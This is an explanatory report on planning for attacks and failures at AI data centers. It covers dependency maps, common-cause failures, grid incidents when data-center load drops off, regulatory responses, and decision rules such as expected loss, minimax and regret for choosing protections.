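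An operator can enforce such a limit by giving each system permission to run for a short period, which remote staff keep renewing. If they can't renew it, the system stops or switches to its reduced service. A 15-minute permission limits unsupervised operation, but an attacker could halt the site by cutting its communications for 15 minutes. A 24-hour permission would prevent that, but leave a malfunctioning agent running for up to a day. The operator could give emergency services longer permissions than agents and provide a second, independent connection for renewals.

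Handing work to another site avoids much of this dilemma, if that site has enough capacity and already holds a trusted copy of the model. Sending the weights during an attack would be slow, and an attacker might fake an emergency to make staff send them. The second site also needs confirmation that the first has stopped. Otherwise, two copies of an agent could do the same job and, for example, pay the same bill twice. If communications fail completely, the second site can wait to start until the first site's permission has expired.

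## Tracing failures that spread

Moving work to a second site helps only if the failure doesn't reach that site. Failures spread in two main ways. In a cascading failure, one breakdown causes the next, for example when users of a failed site overload its neighbor. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several parts directly, for example when every site installs the same faulty software update on the same night.

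Planners need to know which kind of failure they face because the remedies differ. Spare capacity can stop an overload from spreading, but it doesn't help if a faulty update also reaches the spare machines. Running different software at each site would limit the damage from a faulty update but wouldn't prevent an overload.

### Mapping what depends on what

A planner can look for both kinds of failure with a dependency map:

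1. Draw a box for each element, such as a site, a substation or a login system, and an arrow from it to everything that needs it.
2. Mark shared causes. Elements with the same supplier, software or administrator account get the same mark, even if no arrow connects them.
3. Remove one element, or everything that carries one mark.
4. Follow the arrows. Some dependents stop at once, others continue for a while on batteries or fuel, and others slow down. Keep going until nothing more fails.
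5. Put everything back and repeat with two removals at once.
6. Record where the analysis stops, for example at the utility's fence, and what it assumes about everything beyond.

Suppose an AI company serves a model from three sites, each able to handle 40% of peak demand. Sites 1 and 2 get their power from the same substation, while site 3 has its own. The login system runs at sites 1 and 2, and either copy is enough. All three sites install the same updates.

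| Removed | What follows | Peak demand still served |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Logins continue through site 2 | 80% |
| Substation for sites 1 and 2 | Both sites stop when their fuel runs out, and nobody can log in to site 3 | None |
| Common software, after a faulty update | All three sites stop | None |
| Sites 1 and 3 | Site 2 continues alone | 40% |
| Sites 1 and 2 | Nobody can log in to site 3 | None |

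Losing sites 1 and 2 may cost the same in property as losing sites 1 and 3, but it stops the service completely. The map also shows that adding a third copy of the login system at site 3 would be a cheap improvement. The company could then still serve 40% of peak demand after losing the shared substation, although the extra copy wouldn't help with the faulty update.

The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the size of the map. A map with 100 elements has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. Planners can check the pairs with a simple program and use optimization methods to search for the most damaging larger sets. The operator should keep the finished map confidential.

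### How much a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of three availability zones has a 1% chance of a long outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that all three zones have one in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Losing all three at the same moment would be rarer still, because the outages might not overlap.

Reliability engineers correct this kind of calculation with the beta factor (β), the fraction of an element's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. The simplest version assumes that a shared cause always disables every element. If each of n elements fails with probability Q, then:

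Probability that all fail ≈ β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)ⁿ

If a tenth of outages have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. The second term is less than one in a million and hardly matters. This fairly small share of common causes makes losing all three zones about 1,000 times more likely than if all outages were independent.

The table gives the average number of years between losses of every zone.

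| Number of zones | Independent outages | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | About 5,000 | About 900 |
| 3 | 1 million | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |

Adding a fourth zone barely reduces the chance of losing every zone if outages can have a shared cause. Reducing β from 10% to 1% makes the loss of all three zones about a tenth as likely. An operator might reduce β by giving each zone separate administrator accounts or installing updates in one zone at a time.

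β is hard to measure for availability zones because long outages of whole zones are rare. The simple formula also cannot represent a shared cause that disables only some zones, so it would treat the March 2026 outages in two of Amazon's three UAE zones as two independent failures. More complex versions allow for partial losses, but they need even more data.

In a war, one decision can send drones to several zones, so a β based on peacetime outages is far too low. It is better to estimate the chance of war and the chance that an attacker then hits every zone. If these are 2% a year and 25%, the company loses all three zones about once in 200 years, five times as often as in the peacetime estimate. Once a war starts, the chance of losing all three is 25%. The 2% and 25% are invented, and a real planner would have trouble defending any particular values.

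Distance offers limited protection against such an attacker. The three Yandex sites that drones struck within four days were in different regions of Russia. A company that wants its sites to fail independently in a war may have to put them in different countries, but data laws can prevent this, as the Emirati insurance platform found.

### The N-1 rule and the power grid

Grid operators handle similar problems with the N-1 rule. A grid with N major components must keep working after it loses any one of them, without overloading the others or letting the voltage leave its safe range. Suppose three power lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, supply a city that uses 1,800 MW. Each line normally carries 600 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 900 MW each, which is within their capacity.

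If a second line fails before operators can reduce demand, the last line has to carry 1,800 MW, so its protective equipment disconnects it and the city loses power. Under the N-1 rule, the three lines can supply at most 2,000 MW. After any failure, operators rearrange the system so that it can survive another one. Accidents usually leave them time for this, but coordinated attacks may not.

An AI campus can disturb the grid it depends on. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so the grid's frequency falls when a large power station fails and rises when a large consumer disconnects. A disconnection usually raises the local voltage too. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of power stations, but had little reason to prepare for the sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand.

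### Sudden loss of data center load

On July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Sixty data centers dropped off the grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the US grid, investigated the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centers.

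The grid's protection worked properly. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, which caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Control systems at many of the data centers counted these dips and switched to backup power after a set number. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the same moment and stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect it manually. A planner looking only for broken equipment would have found one failed part and missed why so much demand disappeared.

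NERC concluded that neither the voltage nor the frequency had reached a dangerous level. It warned that larger losses could be more serious, and that demand could also cause trouble if it returned too quickly. Data Center Dynamics says the surge might have led to blackouts across Virginia if operators had not intervened. That seems possible, but the measurements suggest the grid still had some margin.

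A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center demand moved to backup power after another line failure in the same area. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by nearly 4% in about a minute. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes the standards allow, and the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour.

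This event combined a common-cause failure with a cascade. The line fault first disconnected about 2,970 MW. That raised the voltage, which disconnected another 1,099 MW about a minute later. The figures are preliminary and add up to more than the total, so they are only a rough guide to the size of each wave.

Similar designs may explain why so many sites reacted together. A commentary in POWER Magazine argues that companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, so their protection systems tend to disconnect under the same conditions. Switching to batteries early protects an individual operator's expensive equipment and has almost no downside for that operator, but it harms the grid when thousands of megawatts switch together.

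These cases help bound the harm from a campus that suddenly stops drawing power. A campus drawing 1,000 MW would be about 1% of the demand on PJM's grid that morning, and PJM coped with a loss nearly four times as large. Losing one such campus is therefore unlikely to destabilize the whole PJM grid, though it could cause local voltage problems. In a country that uses 5,000 MW, the same campus would be a fifth of national demand, and its sudden loss could be far more dangerous.

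### Rules for large computing loads

NERC has so far required more from grid companies than from data centers. In May 2026 it issued an urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven recommended actions. Among other things, the alert advises grid companies to find out how data centers respond to disturbances, study how much demand a single fault could remove, and install recording equipment. The companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the recommendations.

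The alert effectively updates the N-1 rule for grids with many data centers. A planner who studies the loss of one line must now consider the demand that could disappear with it. NERC also wants grid operators to be able to instruct data centers directly during an emergency. After an attack on distant power stations, a grid operator could therefore order a campus to use less power.

Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to prepare mandatory standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the first standards and March 1, 2027 for a plan covering later ones. The proposed standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, and in mid-October they still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC (Walton,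 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

NERC's first standards were not expected to include the most direct remedy, a minimum requirement for ride-through, which is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Wharton expected NERC to add the requirement in 2027. Without waiting for NERC, PJM asked FERC in November to approve ride-through rules for its own region, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Until such rules take effect and operators adjust their equipment, a planner should assume that many data centers in one area could disconnect together again.

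### Campuses with their own small grids

An AI campus can reduce its dependence on the public grid by generating its own power, but small grids can also become unstable. Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, modeled a local grid connecting an AI data center to solar panels and batteries. In their simulations, coordinated cyberattacks on the computing and power systems caused large, sustained swings in frequency at certain times, while neither attack did so alone. The simulations don't establish how a real campus would respond, but they do support testing two failures together even when each seems harmless by itself.

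### Amazon's October 2025 outage

Failures can also spread through software without damaging any equipment. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, a fault began in US-EAST-1, Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia. Amazon's own account describes how it spread:

1. Two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. Other systems could no longer find the database.
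2. The system that starts new virtual servers relied on DynamoDB to keep track of physical machines, so customers couldn't start new servers.
3. Engineers restored the database's address in under three hours. The server system then tried to catch up with so many machines at once that it became overloaded, and engineers had to limit its work.
4. New servers began to start again, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic checks mistook some working machines for broken ones and took them out of service.

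Full recovery took about 15 hours, more than five times as long as the original database fault. A planner who expected dependent systems to recover as soon as the database did would have badly underestimated the outage.

The failure also affected customers who had spread their work over several zones in US-EAST-1, because all the zones used the same regional database service. Many of the affected users were far from Virginia. Snapchat and the messaging app Signal had problems, as did Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain.

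### Outside users in 2026

The 2026 strikes also affected organizations that nobody had attacked, including banks in the Gulf, Russian government services and Ukrainian television channels.

The operator of an AI facility can list its direct customers but may not know who depends on them. A bank that keeps its main computers in its own building might still be unable to accept card payments because its payment processor rents servers at the damaged facility. A backup payment processor that uses the same cloud region could fail too.

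Banks, hospitals and other outside users therefore need their own maps. A hospital could start with a service its patients need, such as ambulance dispatch, and work backward through each supplier until it reaches the sites where the computing happens. The same method applies to AI services. Two products from different companies may use the same model at the same AI facility, so buying both doesn't guarantee a backup.

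An operator can improve its worst-case estimate by asking its most important customers how long they could continue without the site. A shop might manage for a day without its AI assistant, while a dispatch service could need a replacement within minutes. The operator's revenue from each customer is a poor guide to how long that customer could wait.

### Dependencies that a map can miss

Even a careful map of physical systems leaves out some of the connections through which failures spread. In their review *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, point out that failures can also spread through shared software, AI models, data and suppliers. The review is qualitative, so planners can use it to decide where to look but not to estimate how often such failures occur.

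A site can also depend on others without its owner noticing until those sites fail. Some services in Amazon's third UAE zone failed because they needed the other two. The three-site example company would have the same problem if its engineers forgot to draw the arrow from the login system to site 3.

People's reactions can spread a failure further than the equipment does. After the Daejeon fire, officials shut down hundreds of systems that the fire had not destroyed, and in the UAE the fire department cut power to one of Amazon's sites. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a planner who considered only the fire damage would have missed most of the outage. The map should include the people with the authority to close a site and the conditions under which they might close it.

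When one site fails, its demand shifts to the others and can overload them. If three identical sites each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two would have to run at 105%. The load can rise even higher if users keep resending failed requests. To handle the loss of one site, all three must normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity.

| Sites in normal use | Sites lost | Highest safe normal load at each site |
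|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% |

Losing three of six sites resembles the Yandex case, although part of Kaluga kept working. Leaving half their capacity unused would be expensive for most companies. They could instead stop less important services to make room, or rent capacity. Renting may fail after a widespread attack because many companies would need the same machines, and spare capacity was scarce in Russia after the October strikes.

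Training can cause this problem too, if a company moves a stopped run to the site it had reserved for displaced users. Two recovery plans could each look reasonable but rely on the same spare machines, so the map should show reserved capacity as well as equipment in use.

### The branching number

Some analysts summarize how failures spread with a branching number, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use a similar number to describe how many people each infected person infects. If the branching number is r and below one, a chain that starts with one failure has an average total size of:

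1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

With a branching number of 0.5, the average chain contains two failures, including the first. At 0.8 it contains five, and at 0.9 it contains ten. A small increase can therefore add many failures when the number is close to one.

If each failure causes more than one other on average, failures can multiply until operators intervene or few vulnerable parts remain. But a chain can still die out early by chance. For example, if each failure causes 1.2 others on average and the number follows a Poisson distribution, a chain that starts with one failure dies out about two times in three.

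The July 2026 event shows why the branching number is a poor forecast. The second wave was 37% as large as the first. If each later wave had been 37% as large as the one before, the total loss would have been about 4,700 MW. But Wharton's account lists only two waves, and the estimated total was about 3,800 MW. Automatic equipment and human operators lowered the voltage, which may have prevented a third wave. Later waves could also have been larger than the 37% ratio predicts if the grid had started under greater strain.

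An average can also hide the most dangerous element. Suppose one of ten systems would cause eight further failures if it broke down, and the other nine would cause none. The branching number is 0.8, so we would expect chains to stay fairly short. But an attacker who knows which system causes the failures can start with that one. Removing each element in turn is more useful for worst-case planning because it would find this system even if ordinary faults had never affected it.

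## Planning when the probabilities are unknown

A dependency map can show how much damage an attack would do, but not how likely the attack is. Nobody has a reliable figure for that, yet an operator still has to decide how much to spend on stronger buildings or a second site.

### Learning from a record with no attacks

Suppose a group of data centers has gone n site-years without an attack, where a site-year is one site operating for one year. The record alone suggests a rate of zero, but attacks may simply be rare. Statisticians ask how high the yearly chance could be before such a clean record became surprising. If each site has a chance p of suffering an attack in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of no attacks in n site-years is:

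(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the yearly chance of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n years falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the yearly chance is therefore about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

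In October 2026, drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in four days. If an analyst at the end of 2025 had counted 5,000 site-years without a drone or missile strike, the upper limit on the strike rate would have been 0.06% per site per year. At that rate, a company with six data centers could expect a strike about once in 280 years, and strikes on three of them in the same year about once in 230 million years if the strikes were independent.

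The arithmetic was correct, but the 5,000 site-years would have come from a time when armies rarely aimed at data centers, and strikes in a war are not independent. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies made a similar point about terrorism, writing that every assumption in a risk model would change after the first attack.

A planner can count only the site-years that resemble the conditions ahead. If twelve sites survive three years of war, they provide 36 site-years and an upper limit of about 8% on each site's annual risk. That isn't very reassuring, and it assumes the enemy won't change its targets.

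The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the records show 100 serious fires in 10,000 site-years, a rate of 1%, and no truck bombs in 100 site-years, which gives an upper limit of 3%. An operator that compared the two figures would treat truck bombs as three times as likely as fires, only because the record for truck bombs is short. The paper recommends using everything known about a risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation.

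### The dispute over probabilities for attacks

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a computer model of the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. It relied on probabilistic risk assessment, the method of WASH-1400, and treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities came from experts. A National Academies committee thought probability theory was well suited to the subject, but objected to experts guessing what an intelligent enemy would choose, writing that this probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until the department had corrected its flaws.

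Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, used small invented examples to explain the problem. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attackers learn the ranking. They might avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready, avoid the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carry out the third. The ranking would then be wrong because the attackers had read it. Attackers who were unsure of their own chances might instead choose whatever the defenders thought most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

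Another example shows that keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce that toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. Since B looks better to the attacker, the obvious plan is to defend only against B.

But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker would try A. Protecting against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the money saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the attacker acted on better information.

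Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way when skilled attackers favor one method. In Brown and Cox's invented data, attack B was easier than attack A for both skilled attackers, who succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and ordinary attackers, who succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. But because skilled attackers nearly always chose A, 46% of all A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of B attacks. A planner who looked only at these overall rates could mistakenly conclude that A needed the stronger defenses. The same mistake could arise in comparing drone strikes with break-ins at data centers, if states had flown the drones and amateurs had attempted the break-ins.

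DHS (2008) rejected much of the committee's criticism in its reply to the committee's draft report. It said intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. DHS also consulted outside specialists, some of whom thought that analyzing terrorism without probabilistic risk assessment would have serious shortcomings.

The best argument for using probabilities is probably that planners can't set priorities without them. An operator that installs sprinklers but no nuclear shelter has already judged fire to be more likely than a nuclear attack. Writing that judgment down at least lets others challenge it. *The Path Forward*, a later National Academies report, recommended that DHS keep a framework based on threat, vulnerability and consequences, while recognizing how complex each of them is for terrorism.

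Both sides had some stake in the dispute. Gerald Brown served on the committee that reviewed the DHS model and had helped develop one of the alternatives the committee recommended. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who wrote a supporting note for the DHS reply, also cowrote the 2010 article that Brown and Cox criticized.

How well past frequencies predict attacks on an AI facility may depend on the attacker. Thefts and break-ins happen fairly often and are mostly opportunistic, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide. Past frequencies are a much worse guide to sabotage by a state, which can study one campus for years and wait for a weakness.

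### Letting the attacker choose the target

Attacker-defender optimization replaces the guess about what an enemy will do with a calculation of the worst it could do. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied the approach to the US oil reserve, a section of the border patrol and an electricity grid. The fullest version has three steps:

1. The defender protects some parts of the system, within a budget.
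2. The attacker sees the protections and picks the remaining targets whose loss would do the most harm, within a limit such as the number of teams available.
3. The operator reroutes work to keep as much of the system running as possible.

A computer then looks for the set of protections that leaves the attacker with the least harmful worst attack. In symbols, the problem is:

min(w) max(x) min(y) cost

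Here w stands for the protections, x for the attack and y for the way the operator runs what is left.

For example, the three-site company from the dependency map can serve 40% of peak demand from each site. Sites 1 and 2 share a substation and hold the only copies of the login system. The company can add a third copy of the login system at site 3, strengthen the substation so that no attack in the plan can disable it, or do both. The table leaves out attacks through shared software.

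| Protection | Demand served after the worst single attack | Demand served after the worst two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Third copy of the login system | 40% | None |
| Stronger substation | 80% | None |
| Both | 80% | 40% |

If the attacker can strike only once, the stronger substation is better than the third login copy, and having both is no better than having the substation alone. If the attacker can strike twice, each protection is useless alone, but together they keep 40% of the service running. The company therefore can't rank the protections by fixed values and buy from the top of the list.

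Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, give this as a reason not to rank individual components. They measure the importance of a group of components by removing it and recalculating the best way to run the system. In their example, a network supplies fuel to 14 locations. Moving a barrel along one link costs $1, and failing to deliver it costs $10. The total cost is $25 when everything works, and the damage from an attack is the increase in that cost. An AI company could set similar penalties for dropped requests and delayed training.

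The method assumes that the attacker moves after the defender, understands the system perfectly and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues call these assumptions strong but prudent, since a less informed attacker can't do more harm than the model predicts. They also found that public sources often contain everything an attacker would need to know. Because the defender still has to guess how many targets the attacker can hit, Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for attackers of different strengths.

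DHS called it unrealistic to assume that terrorists know which attack would be worst, because even the government's models can't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. This objection is probably weaker for data centers, since the effects of losing a substation are easier to predict than the course of an epidemic.

A more general objection is that preparing for the cleverest possible attack can use up money that would do more good against a more likely one. The National Academies committee concedes in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its 2008 review, that this approach is very conservative, but considers it good management. That judgment depends on what else the money could buy.

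### Expected loss, worst loss and regret

An operator that has worked out what each attack would cost still needs a rule for choosing between plans. Suppose it can concentrate its computing on one campus, harden that campus, or disperse the work over several sites. The table gives invented losses over the planning period, as a percentage of the campus's value. These include the cost of protection, so hardening costs 8% and dispersing 45% even if no attack comes.

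| Plan | No attack | One strike | Campaign of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| Harden | 8 | 40 | 90 |
| Disperse | 45 | 60 | 70 |

Expected loss is the average loss, weighted by probability. If the chances are 95% for no attack, 4% for one strike and 1% for a campaign, concentrating has an expected loss of 4.5% of the campus's value:

0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 87 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 4.5

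Hardening comes to 10.1% and dispersing to about 45.9%, so a company that follows this rule concentrates its computing.

The rule suits an owner who has many separate sites and could survive losing any one of them, because good and bad luck tend to even out across the sites. An insurer with a broad portfolio is in roughly this position. But a company with a single campus will never experience the average loss of 4.5%, because it loses either nothing or at least 87%.

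The minimax rule ignores the probabilities and chooses the plan with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 100% for concentrating, 90% for hardening and 70% for dispersing, so the company disperses. This is defensible if a loss above 70% would bankrupt the company or leave a country without essential computing. Otherwise it can be very wasteful. Under the assumed probabilities, the company has a 95% chance of spending 45% of the campus's value on protection against an attack that never comes.

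Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen plan and the loss from the plan that would have been best in hindsight. The lowest loss is 0 with no attack, 40 after one strike and 70 after a campaign. Subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column gives the regrets.

| Plan | No attack | One strike | Campaign of strikes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
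| Concentrate | 0 | 47 | 30 | 47 |
| Harden | 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Disperse | 45 | 20 | 0 | 45 |

Under the minimax regret rule, managers would choose hardening because it has the smallest figure in the last column. It is never more than 20 points worse than the best choice. The rule makes sense for managers who don't trust any of the probabilities and will have to defend the decision whatever happens.

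A weakness of regret is that it depends on which options are listed. In the table, dispersing is slightly better than concentrating, with a largest regret of 45 compared with 47. If engineers find that the campus can't be hardened and delete that row, the largest regret for concentrating falls to 30, while dispersing stays at 45. Concentrating is then better, even though its losses haven't changed. A planner who uses this rule should check that nobody has added or removed an option to influence the result.

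### Asking experts for probabilities

A company that prefers to plan by expected loss needs probabilities, and for rare attacks these usually come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. The organizer defines the event precisely, asks the experts separately and combines their answers. Some methods give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

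In the DHS model, a large practical example, experts gave each event a range of possible probabilities, with a likelihood for each, rather than a single probability. The National Academies committee showed that using the average of each range would have produced the same results. DHS also ran a simpler scoring analysis and reports that it confirmed 75–80% of the model's priorities. This shows that the priorities didn't depend much on the method, but not that either analysis could predict an attack.

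Brown and Cox doubt that experts can make such predictions. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting as evidence that expert probabilities for the actions of foreign governments and fighters tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments found that some people do considerably better than chance, but those forecasters mostly answered questions about the following year or so, and an AI campus has to operate for much longer.

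How experts' estimates are combined can matter as much as which experts are asked. Suppose three experts put the chance of any attack on the campus at 0.1%, 2% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 4%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures' product) is about 1.3%.

Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. In the example above, one strike was four times as likely as a campaign. If that ratio holds, hardening has a lower expected loss than concentrating only when the total chance of an attack is above about 17%. All three experts' estimates are below that, so the company would choose to concentrate no matter which expert it believed. Brown and Cox point out that information that can't change a decision has no value, even if it makes the predictions more accurate. The company would do better to ask whether anyone can make a good case for a figure above 17%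 than to try to settle which expert is right.

### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, applies this reasoning on a larger scale. Analysts start with a plan, test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for conditions the failures have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They don't need to agree on how likely each future is until they know which ones make the plan fail.

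RAND researchers used the method in the 2000s with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California that was worried about climate change. The agency's long-term plan worked well in many futures but did badly in some of the drier ones. The researchers found that saving more water early, then monitoring conditions and adding supplies when needed, would make the plan much less vulnerable.

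Unlike a drought, an attacker can respond to the plan. A company that tests its sites against a thousand random strikes could miss the combination an enemy would choose. The futures for an AI facility should therefore include attackers who know about its protections, which means combining the method with attacker-defender optimization.

Brown and Cox recommend a related technique called robust optimization. The planner sets a range for each probability and chooses the plan whose largest expected loss within those ranges is smallest. Suppose the company puts the chance of one strike between 1% and 20%, and the chance of a campaign between 0.5% and 10%. The largest expected loss is 27.4% for concentrating, 22.6% for hardening and 50.5% for dispersing, so the company hardens the campus.

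This is less extreme than the minimax rule because the company can still treat a campaign as unlikely. But the result depends on the ends of the ranges, and experts may disagree about those too. With upper limits of 4% for one strike and 1% for a campaign, the company would again choose to concentrate.

### Thinking in possibilities

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Worst Cases* (2006) that organizations focus too much on how likely a disaster is and too little on what it would do. An official who hears that the chance is one in a million may stop thinking about the consequences. Clarke wants planners to complement probabilities with possibilistic thinking, which starts by asking what could happen and how bad it would be.

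The 2026 strikes are a good argument for considering what a loss would do as well as how likely it is. Judging by the odds alone, a cloud customer in Bahrain could reasonably have ignored the danger of losing a whole region, but considering the effects of such a loss would have revealed that every backup was in the same region. Copying the data elsewhere would often have been cheap and would also have helped after many other kinds of disaster. Brown and colleagues similarly urge civilian planners to prepare for what is possible instead of what subjective assessments suggest is likely.

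The main objection to worst-case planning is that a planner can always imagine a worse case. After preparing for the loss of one campus, a planner can imagine losing two, then every campus in the country, then the factories that make the chips. Each step seems to justify more spending, and no evidence can show that the next one is impossible. A Cato Institute paper on American counterterrorism argues for testing such spending against its benefits and an acceptable level of risk. It finds that the US government had done very little of this testing while spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

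Precautions can create worst cases of their own. A larger fuel store, for example, makes a larger fire if it ignites. A planner who considers only the disasters a precaution would prevent will tend to overinvest in it.

An operator can bound the worst case it plans for by limiting the attackers' resources in its design basis threat, much as Brown and colleagues limit the number of teams. It can then calculate how likely an attack would have to be for each protection to pay for itself. If a second substation costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss, it breaks even when the chance of that attack over the substation's lifetime is 5%. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above or well below 5%. Even if they agree that it is below, an operator that couldn't survive the loss can still buy the substation, just as people pay more for home insurance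 than they expect to get back in claims.

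## Choosing protections and testing the plan

Break-even chances let an operator compare protections that work in different ways. A net may keep a drone away from a cooling unit, while a backup abroad saves customers' data but doesn't protect the building. Most operators will need several protections, because no single one prevents every loss.

| Protection | Loss it mainly reduces | Main cost | How it can fail |
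|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of data and models elsewhere | Data | Storage and network links | The attacker reaches the copies too |
| Backup computing capacity | Service | Up to a second set of machines | Others are using it, or the law forbids the move |
| Several distant sites | Property and service | Duplicate plant and staff, slower training | An attacker strikes several sites in one week |
| Nets, screens and walls | Property | A modest share of the building's cost | A heavier weapon gets through |
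| Underground construction | Property | A more expensive building that is harder to cool | Power, cooling and cables share one way in |
| Spare equipment | Length of the outage | Equipment that sits unused | The spares burn too, or the building is gone |
| State air defense | All of them | Mostly public money | The state needs it elsewhere |

### Backup capacity in other countries

The web host MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia before a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data center. Only about one in 20 of its customers lost service. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that the company had roughly doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack. A web host can afford such spare capacity more easily than an AI company, because ordinary servers cost far less than AI servers.

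A full duplicate of the hypothetical gigawatt campus would cost another $48 billion, more than the $44.5 billion the operator would lose if an attack destroyed two of the four buildings. Building the duplicate purely as a backup would therefore make little sense even if such an attack were certain. The operator could instead split its work between two smaller sites and use the machines that users would need in an emergency to run experiments and other jobs that can be postponed.

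Copies of data are far cheaper than spare accelerators. Yandex used to make cloud customers turn on backups themselves, and customers who had no backups lost data in the October strikes. It now turns backups on automatically for every new virtual machine, according to Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* (2026). Customers can still decline, and some probably will, judging by Doug Madory's comment to Stokel-Walker that many cloud customers avoid spreading their work over several regions because of the cost and complexity.

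An operator without its own reserve capacity can ask competitors for help. Yandex arranged for Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud to take in its customers' data and services quickly, according to Kommersant. But on October 18, drones also attacked a VK data center. VK said its services remained available, though monitoring sites recorded a surge in complaints. Before relying on a partner, a planner should ask whether the same enemy would want to attack that partner too.

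### Laws that keep data at home

Data-residency rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country, can make a foreign backup illegal. Russian law forbids storing Russians' personal data abroad, according to CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026). After the October strikes, an association of online retailers asked the government for a temporary exemption. Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026) reports that the exemption would let companies that could not keep critical systems running in Russia use data centers in friendly countries while they recovered, until March 1, 2028 at the latest.

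A presidential decree of November 2 lets a government subcommission allow the temporary use of foreign computing if the FSB, Russia's security service, agrees. Sergei Saiganov of the consultancy Comply told Kommersant that industry-specific rules and laws on Russia's "sovereign internet" create barriers beyond those involving personal data, and that friendly countries don't have many data centers anyway.

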